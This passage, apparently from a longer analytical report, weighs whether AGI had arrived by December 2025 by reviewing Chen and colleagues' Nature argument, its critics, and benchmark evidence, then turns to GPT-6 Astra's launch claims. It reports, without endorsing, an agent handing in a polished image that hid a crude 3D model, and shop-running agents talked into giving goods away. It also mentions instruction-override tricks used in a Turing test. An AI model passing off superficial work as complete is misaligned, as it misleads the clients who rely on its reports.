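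Cherny and Kernion worked for the company that sells the model, but some outsiders were nearly as impressed. SmarterX (2026) collected statements from several, including Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google. Dogan gave Claude Code a description of a problem that Google engineers had worked on since the previous year, and in an hour it generated what they had built. Having seen a year's work on the problem presumably helped Dogan describe it. METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

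A 50% success rate is too low for most employers. Sequoia Capital's *2026* called such agents "functionally AGI", loosely defining AGI as "the ability to figure things out", but put the length of work they could do reliably at about 30 minutes. Sequoia also acknowledged that they lose track of context and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction.

*AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (Sloan, 2026) gives the earliest date of all, 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could beat specialised models at a wide range of language tasks. Sloan, a novelist and programmer, chooses that date because he thinks the important word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general". He imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the researchers, and is sure they would call those models AGI. *AGI is Here* uses a similar test, based on what its author would have expected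 of AGI in 2018, but concludes that AGI arrived with the models of February 2026.

Tests of this kind are good evidence that people have raised their standards, but weaker evidence that models met the old ones. A researcher in 2020 who saw a machine write a working program from a one-line request would have assumed that it could also remember the request the next day, because before language models, everyone who could write such a program could also do that. Sloan concedes part of this, distinguishing the models' "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a person who keeps working at an unfamiliar problem.

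### The argument of Chen and colleagues

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made the most careful case for arrival. It appeared in the journal Nature in February 2026, after a year of discussion between a philosopher (Eddy Keming Chen), a computer scientist (Mikhail Belkin), a linguist (Leon Bergen) and a specialist in AI ethics and policy (David Danks). The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

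1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means being competent, and not just superficially, in many kinds of thinking. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superintelligence.
3. We judge whether other people have it from their behaviour, and should judge machines the same way.
4. Current language models behave as a generally intelligent system would, in conversation and in expert problem-solving.
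5. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

Some people deny that even humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call this view coherent but set it aside. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, considers setting it aside the important step. He doubts that Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper inspired their article, would have done so, since Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer but may never have thought of intelligence as universal. This matters less than it seems for dating AGI, because one can ask whether machines match people without deciding whether to call human intelligence general.

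Under the second premise, a machine can have general intelligence without meeting four demands that critics often make. It doesn't need perfect knowledge, which few people have even of their own specialty, or the ability to do every cognitive task, which nobody has. It doesn't need to work like a human brain, which is only one possible design for a mind. Requiring it to surpass humanity confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Chen told Johnson, a writer at the University of California San Diego, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Chen and colleagues also think companies have distorted the question by demanding perfect reliability or instant learning, which matter for profits but are more than anyone asks of a person.

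Each of the four points is reasonable, but together they justify discounting fewer of the models' gaps than they appear to. Some people can't do algebra or write a letter, and such gaps don't show a lack of general intelligence. But the 2025 models lacked some abilities that almost every healthy adult has, such as remembering last week's instructions. The fact that nobody can do everything is a weaker reason to discount gaps like these than to discount a model's not knowing Finnish.

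A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* argues that the comparison is unfair to humans. Language models have access to memory, data and energy that no human has, and the commenter would expect a person with those resources to do at least as well. They compare the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair objection to a claim about efficiency, but it doesn't apply to a definition based on what a system can do, regardless of the resources it uses.

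The blog reply *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the conclusion because Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Their article starts from a common definition of general intelligence, a system that can do *almost all* cognitive tasks that a human can. Flexible competence in many fields is a weaker condition, since a system could have it and still fail at a third of what office workers do.

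### The evidence and its dates

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They argue that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that AGI does not require the third because so few people reach it.

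The main evidence for the lowest tier is an experiment that Jones and Bergen (Benjamin, not Leon) ran at the same university and reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). A judge exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

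Jones and Bergen instructed some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, uses some slang, leaves out apostrophes and final full stops, and usually answers in fewer than five words. They also instructed these models not to have, or pretend to have, broad knowledge of the world. Software delayed each message to imitate reading, thinking and typing. They had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

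| System | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so judges found GPT-4.5 with the persona more convincing than the real people it competed against. This was new. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 with the best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, against 66% for humans. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where each judge talked to only one partner, the figures were 54% and 67%.

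The experiment is strong evidence of fluent conversation but weak evidence of broader intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a partner was human, so the model had to hide its knowledge, one of its greatest strengths, to pass. Judges did best when they wrote something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did either.

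Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks don't explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But they say the test measures humanlikeness rather than directly testing intelligence, and they suggest longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the judges were strangers to their partners and were not recruited to be adversarial. None of this weakens Chen and colleagues' case much, since their lowest tier requires only adequate conversation.

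The Olympiad results are stronger evidence. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write full proofs for six new problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of that year's problems. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the contestants won. The contest's coordinators graded Gemini's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

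Neither model could have memorised the answers, and a written proof is hard to produce by guessing. However, models can practise on decades of past Olympiads, and mathematics suits a training method that rewards a model whenever a checker confirms its answer. A gold medal is therefore excellent evidence that a model can reason through new mathematics of a familiar type, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a messy job with no answer key.

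All of this evidence existed by December 2025, although the Nature article appeared two months later, so the argument applies to the systems of 2025 and not just the stronger models of 2026. But AGI requires one system with all these abilities, and the evidence came from several. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, Google and OpenAI used other models for the Olympiad, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced much of the striking evidence about coding. The leading models were similar enough that a single model of late 2025 could plausibly have done all three, but these results do not demonstrate that.

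### Objections and replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The most familiar is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it and so must fail on truly new problems. The Olympiad results are evidence against that prediction. A commenter on Leiter Reports adds that "only predicting words" is an outdated description of how models learn. Developers now also train them on human ratings, on criticism of their own answers, and on long practice at problems whose answers a program can check.

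The philosopher of law Brian Leiter, who runs that blog, offers a more specific version of the objection. Language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges are sometimes moved by policy or political preference but leave this out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions never learns about it. Another commenter replies that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant foreign lawyer who had read only the published opinions would make the same mistake. But the example does show that some of what people know at work never gets into text.

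A related objection is that language models have no internal model of the physical world. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a system that can correctly describe what would happen to a full glass on a tilting table understands something about glasses and tables. People who think understanding involves more than correct answers will reject this standard.

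Chen and colleagues also reject the idea that intelligence needs a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intellect. But Hawking grew up with a healthy body, so his example shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, not that anyone could acquire it without a body. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that some of the cognitive tasks people do involve controlling their movements, so a system without a body can't do everything the article's starting definition covers. However, the phrase "almost all" in that definition leaves some room for exceptions, and many definitions of AGI leave out physical work.

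The reply about agency is less convincing. Language models do not form goals of their own or begin work unprompted, and even coding agents usually wait for a user to start them. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately but only when asked. A critic on Leiter Reports responds that a general intelligence must cope with open-ended situations in which nobody has specified the task, so it must be able to work out what is worth doing. For example, if a new manager is told only to "sort out the warehouse", most of the job is deciding what the problems are. A defender there answers that reasoning models already appear to set themselves subgoals, and that companies have chosen to keep their products from developing their own goals because unpredictable goals would be dangerous. If so, we can infer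 little from the models' passivity about what they could do, but ordinary use also provides little evidence that they can set good goals.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about hallucination by noting that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often state falsehoods with confidence. This shows that a confident error doesn't by itself disqualify a system, but it doesn't address how errors are distributed. One Daily Nous commenter observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of their answers are shaky, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. That difference would matter to anyone relying on the answers, even if the professor and the model made equally many mistakes.

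Another objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This reply is sound if intelligence means what a system can do. But under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, so Chen and colleagues are assuming that Chollet is wrong.

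### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on its third premise, that we should infer intelligence from a machine's behaviour as we do with people. Many critics could accept that general intelligence needn't be perfect and that the models succeeded at conversation and mathematics. But the conclusion follows only if success on those tasks means roughly the same for a machine as for a person. Chen and colleagues defend the premise by pointing out that we judge other people's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and credit them with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than the models have provided. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus have since published a reply disputing the conclusion.

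The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. In principle, a table listing a suitable response to every possible message could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This refutes the idea that intelligence is simply good behaviour. But Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the table is not a serious rival explanation for how a real model solves a new problem, because, as Maudlin agrees, it might have to be larger than the visible universe.

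Maudlin's other point, which is harder to answer, is that how much a piece of behaviour proves depends on what else we know about its source. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that skilled people have spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, an answer from a language model is weaker evidence of ability than the same answer from a person, because we know that the person has a human brain and grew up as we did, whereas engineers trained the model on human writing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded in 2023 that passing an exam is weaker evidence of ability when developers have tuned the model to that exam.

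Defenders can reply that by late 2025 nobody had to rely on a few exams. People were using the models for an enormous variety of tasks, many of which no developer had foreseen, and this direct evidence left less to infer. Still, most of those tasks were short and involved text or code. A teenager who wins gold at the Olympiad can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation and learn a summer job. Inferring such abilities from exam results would have failed at least once for the models of 2025, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the Hendrycks scorecard.

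David Duffy, another Daily Nous commenter, offers the best defence on this point. He compares language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doesn't think such a deficit means someone lacks general intelligence. The comparison is fair, and it supports Chen and colleagues' claim about what kind of mind a language model is. It gives less support to the claim that the models of 2025 performed at human level across most cognitive tasks, because a patient who can't form new memories also can't hold most jobs.

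## The case that it had not

People who deny that AGI had arrived by 2025 argue in two ways. Some say that no number of good answers can prove general intelligence, because a machine may produce them by a process that lacks the flexibility of human thought. Others judge machines by what they do, but say that the models of 2025 still couldn't do enough to count as AGI.

### What success on tests proves

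Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue the first way in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues. In a summary reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro says that people who claim AGI has arrived replace the term's original meaning with success on benchmarks, mistake that success for an ability to handle novelty, and ignore that very different processes can produce the same output.

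Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter, among others, to show that AGI originally meant robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They are right that the early researchers wanted more than exam results. But Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent collects, and Gubrud's 1997 definition required machines to be usable in nearly any job that needs a human mind. The early definitions therefore support requiring breadth and adaptability, but not requiring that the machine work in any particular way inside.

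The stronger complaint is that benchmarks isolate a narrow skill and remove most of the real situation around it. Companies also have a large financial incentive to score well, so they train models on the tests themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept answering correctly when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the questions. A model that answers correctly without the information needed to work out the answer has probably learned something about the test rather than about medicine.

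Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about mathematics. By early 2026 language models had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They replied that the proofs mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. That may have been a fair description of those proofs, but in September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

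### The experiment on news sources

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that similar answers can come from different processes, and their main evidence is an experiment on judging news outlets. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses outlets against written standards. The models identified 85–97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but two of them also labeled about a third of the reliable outlets unreliable.

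Loru and colleagues then withheld the homepages and supplied only the web addresses. Gemini's F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every outlet in a category without false alarms, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78. The model could evidently do most of the task from what it already knew about the outlets. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since people also judge newspapers from prior knowledge.

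In the second part, 50 people and a group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the outlet was reliable. Both groups usually ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured openness about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people cared more about manipulative language and the quality of the writing.

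So the people and the model did weigh different things. But the experiment gives little support to the claim that human judgment is better. On the 27 Italian outlets that both groups assessed, the people's verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable outlet, but they were far too suspicious of the others and rejected 77% of those that the people had accepted. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models often matched human verdicts, and that people held back when evidence was thin but models did not. In this comparison the verdicts often differed, and everyone had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", which left little room for holding back.

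The conclusions about process are also indirect, because Loru and colleagues inferred how the models judged from the keywords they produced and the criteria they chose. They wrote that models "may rely on lexical associations". Quattrociocchi goes further in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, comparing a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The models in the experiment, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were also much less capable than the best models of December 2025. The experiment does show that matching answers needn't come from the same method, but Chen and colleagues could accept that without giving up any of their premises.

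### Whether people are judged any differently

Chen and colleagues reply that we also judge other people to be intelligent without looking inside their heads. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, answers that the cases differ. Science cannot yet fully explain how the human mind produces behaviour, and people formed the concept of intelligence from human minds. Engineers built language models, and Vannacci argues that the models' known operating principle, predicting the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if there were evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

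No well-understood machine could ever pass this test. If neuroscientists one day explained every human decision by the firing of cells, the same rule would give us no reason to call humans intelligent. An explanation at the level of cells or word predictions doesn't rule out intelligence at a higher level, just as an account of a calculator's circuits doesn't show that it isn't dividing. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't tell us how it makes those predictions, and any reasoning would be found in that process.

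Others reject the behavioural standard itself. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Salvaggio argues that behaving as if one knows something is different from knowing it.

The philosopher Edward Feser gives a more developed version of this objection in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013). He argues that when a person adds two numbers, they are definitely adding, but a calculator's physical behaviour can't settle whether it is adding or following a different rule. That rule could give the same results as addition for every sum the calculator has ever done, but give the answer 5 for some larger numbers. Observing more behaviour or examining the circuits wouldn't settle the question either, because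 any set of physical facts fits more than one rule. Feser concludes that no purely physical process is ever definitely adding, or reasoning in general, so a computer can only simulate thought.

An obvious objection is that brains are physical too, and other people's sums also fit many rules. Feser accepts that the argument applies to brains and holds that human thought is not wholly physical. He argues that denying that people really add or reason would be self-defeating, because the denial is itself a piece of reasoning. Readers who think the brain does all our thinking will look for a mistake in an earlier step, perhaps in the claim that human thought is as definite as it feels. The argument applies equally to a pocket calculator, GPT-5.2 and any computer of the year 2100, so it supports "never" rather than "not by 2025". It also does not affect definitions of AGI that require only performance.

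How an AI system produces its work matters more clearly when it has practical consequences. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gives AI agents projects that clients once paid freelancers to do. In one, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, shows that GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture but made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have come from was crude and misshapen. Anyone who saw only the picture would have overestimated the work, but they could have found the problem by opening the 3D model, without needing a theory of mind.

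Similarly, an employer who learns that a job candidate memorised the answers to the entrance test expects the candidate to struggle with different questions, but doesn't conclude that the candidate has no mind. If a language model's inner process is as shallow as Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe, the model should fail when the work is long, practical or unfamiliar. Researchers can test that without settling what understanding is.

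### The gaps on Todd's list

Todd accepts the behavioural standard and still says no. In early 2026 he wrote that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others:

- running anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom;
- learning from experience that goes back further than about a week;
- visual navigation, including some simple websites;
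- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it;
- knowing how confident to be in a statement.

He was discussing models slightly newer than those of December 2025, so the earlier ones almost certainly had these gaps too.

A list of failures like this is good evidence about the models of its time but poor evidence of a permanent limit, because such lists go out of date quickly. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023), with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, rejected Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim. One of the examples was multiplying five-digit numbers, which Marcus's nine-year-old could do better than a language model. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on that year's AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students.

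Some people reply to Todd that models already had the raw intelligence for AGI and lacked only scaffolding, the software around the model. Todd doubts this, because some of the gaps look like missing skills. He adds that if nobody has built the right scaffolding, we don't yet have AGI. Later results suggest he underrated the scaffolding argument, since better scaffolding has sometimes raised scores dramatically. But his second point still holds for dating AGI, because a system that nobody built in 2025 had not arrived, even if someone could have built it then.

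### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that somebody has paid for. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, audio, data analysis and game development. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on the result. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time.

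When the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of projects. Scale Labs' running scoreboard for the index gives 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% for GPT-5.2 and 1.25% for Gemini 3 Pro, the leading models at the end of that year. Those percentages correspond to nine, six and three projects out of 240, so the order of the three models means little, but all of them failed at nearly every project. In the launch tests, 46% of the failures involved amateurish work and 36% incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Some agents drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

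By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, though under more generous conditions. The early agents had a budget of $30 per project. The later ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The 2025 models might have done somewhat better in those conditions, but 3.75% is far below a pass.

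A bigger problem is that the index compares an agent with a specialist in each project, and no single person could do well on all the projects. A good animator can't usually design a building or separate the vocals from a recording, and a randomly chosen adult might score no better than Opus 4.5. The result therefore counts against the claim that AI could replace the remote workforce in 2025, or match skilled people at most tasks. It counts much less against the argument of Chen and colleagues, who compare a model with an individual human.

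The index also supports Todd's point about long projects less than it first seems to. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, the newer models succeeded about as often on the long ones as on the short ones. The models' failures depended instead on the kind of work, so time horizons, which rank models by the length of task they can complete, fit these results poorly. Mazeika and colleagues also left out all projects that required dealing with a client, though organising a contractor is difficult partly because other people delay, misunderstand and change their minds.

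### Well-specified office tasks

The same models look much more capable on GDPval, a test from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their real work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and accountants, and take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, in autumn 2025, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

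OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, published on 11 December 2025, reported that the new model matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on the GDPval tasks. It won 49.8% outright, tied about 21% and lost about 29%. OpenAI called it the company's first model to perform at or above the level of human experts, and said that it worked more than 11 times as fast as they did, for less than 1% of the cost. Scores have kept rising, but the later ones are hard to compare with these because the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the GDPval tasks to rate models against each other instead of against professionals. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* put Claude Opus 5 in the lead in those ratings in August 2026.

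GPT-5.2 matched professionals on 71% of the tasks in GDPval but 2.5% of a set of freelance projects, although both tests give the model a written brief and compare the result with paid human work. Much of the gap must come from the type of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which are closer to what language models learn from, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, sound or video. The evaluators may also have applied different standards. In GDPval, two human experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time, so the verdicts depend a good deal on personal taste.

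Some outsiders thought GDPval's scores were too high. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model's launch, quotes Adam Karvonen, who had supplied tasks in manufacturing. Claude Opus scored near human level on GDPval in that field, but Karvonen found its work on those tasks "completely awful". This is one person's view of one field, but he knew what a good answer looked like.

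The test also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their tasks come with full context, allow one attempt, and exclude work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. Performance got worse when they removed some of the context. Most office jobs require people to work from incomplete instructions and ask questions. GDPval is strong evidence that by December 2025 AI matched experts at many well-defined office tasks, but much weaker evidence that it could do the jobs those tasks came from.

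### Using computers and judging confidence

On Todd's point about visual navigation, the best models in December 2025 could recognise a button fairly easily but still struggled to finish jobs that took dozens of correct steps. Using a programming tool, GPT-5.2 scored 86.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can interpret detailed screenshots of professional software. Its predecessor had scored 64.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but only 46.3% on Toolathlon, in which an agent has to complete long jobs across many applications. Claude Opus 4.5 led on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a text command line, with 59.3%, according to R&D World.

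AI models have since become much better at using computers, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the best yet. But in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety still considered operating professional software one of the weakest skills of AI agents.

GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on one set of simulated customer-support calls for a telephone company. The simulated customers had problems to solve and weren't trying to trick the model, so this result doesn't refute Todd's point about scams.

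As for confidence, OpenAI found at least one error in 12% of GPT-5.2's answers to typical ChatGPT questions when it could not search the web, and in 6% when it could. Those rates are respectable, but they measure accuracy, not whether the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. A better test is what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 guessed on half of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, instead of admitting it didn't know, so at least one leading model still had this problem after 2025.

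### Unfamiliar puzzles

If models only recombined familiar patterns, they should do badly on Chollet's ARC puzzles, which are designed to be unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-2, the version used in 2025, a solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, works out the rule and applies it to another grid. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, scored 17.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% in December. The increase could reflect better reasoning, a lot of practice on similar puzzles, or both.

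Results on the next version suggest that the skill didn't carry over well. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Every leading model scored below 1% when it launched in 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% and was newer than any model available in December 2025. This is the best evidence for Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that the models of the time were brittle when faced with something new.

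That did not stay true for long. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had almost solved ARC-AGI-3 when its software preserved its reasoning between moves, though it did much worse otherwise. ARC Prize found in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The software's effect is also a reason for some caution about the earlier scores, because a model that loses its reasoning between moves will look worse at learning than it is.

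### Long games and vending machines

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a children's game that takes a person a few dozen hours, in May 2025. Todd's most striking example, that the leading models couldn't beat Pokémon, is therefore wrong as stated. But Gemini took hundreds of hours, and a programmer had given it software that read facts directly from the game's memory and kept a map. Anthropic's Claude models, which played with less help, had not finished *Pokémon Red* by the end of the year. A child plays from the screen alone, without an engineer's help, and remembers which caves are dead ends. This suggests that the models of 2025 could complete a long game if people made up for their weak vision and memory.

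The vending-machine trials tested similar abilities with money at stake. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers' messages. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. In December 2025 a later version in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom lost hundreds of dollars after reporters persuaded it to give away its goods.

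Models did better in a simulation. Andon Labs, which helped to run the office trials, also built Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, ended with about $5,500 on average, so the best models of that month could keep a simple business going over thousands of decisions. Models did badly in the office trials when inventive people tried to get free snacks, which supports Todd's point about scams more than his point about long projects. The employees and reporters were trying unusually hard, but a shop assistant who gave in to them would still lose the job.

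### The verdict for December 2025

The table applies the main kinds of definition to the best system of December 2025. It favours AI by treating the best results of several systems as if one system had achieved them all. Its conclusion on the economic definition is firmer than Aguilera Briones's, because the freelance projects directly tested whether AI could do such work unaided, and it mostly could not.

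| Kind of definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Models could attempt almost any task posed in words, including ones nobody had planned for |
| Flexible competence in many fields, compared with an individual human (Chen and colleagues) | Met, if gaps in memory and vision don't count | Expert-level results in mathematics, coding and much office work |
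| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Cannot be judged | Nobody can compute the score, and the scale has no human mark |
| Efficiency at learning new skills, at human level (Chollet) | Failed | Slightly newer models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| At least the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI") | Failed | Strong on well-specified documents, but poor at most design, audio and video work and unable to learn over weeks |
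| All ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Failed | GPT-5 scored 57%, and Todd doubts that even GPT-5.4 would reach 100% |
| Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Failed | At most 3.75% of freelance projects done to a professional standard |
| Every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence) | Failed | One clear failure is enough, and there were many |
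| Able to transform society like the industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | Cannot be judged | The definition concerns effects that could take years to appear |
| Real understanding, whatever the behaviour (Feser, Salvaggio) | Cannot be judged by tests | Those who hold this view don't accept performance as proof |

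## The claims made for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, almost nine months after GPT-5.2. It is much stronger than the models of 2025, so whether it counts as AGI is a separate question.

### What Brockman and Huang said

At a press briefing on launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people could reasonably call Astra the first AGI, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026). He was more definite about his own opinion, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there," as quoted by StudioMeyer, a company blog. But he left readers to decide whether the model qualified, The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI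 era," which was quoted in headlines including Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The closest he came to defining AGI was a system that learns from its users and adapts to their needs. He didn't mind whether it did so by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself.

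On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X: "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived," and congratulated OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang offered no evidence that AGI had arrived, and his interest in selling chips is a reason to want some, though it doesn't make the claim false.

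Huang had already made such an announcement in March 2026, when he said "We've achieved AGI" (Kahn, 2026). He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). If he was right then, AGI arrived before Astra.

Neither man set a threshold for AGI. The Next Web thinks Brockman was relying on OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that this phrase doesn't specify which humans, or smarter at what. According to the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

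### Why the announcement had no legal effect

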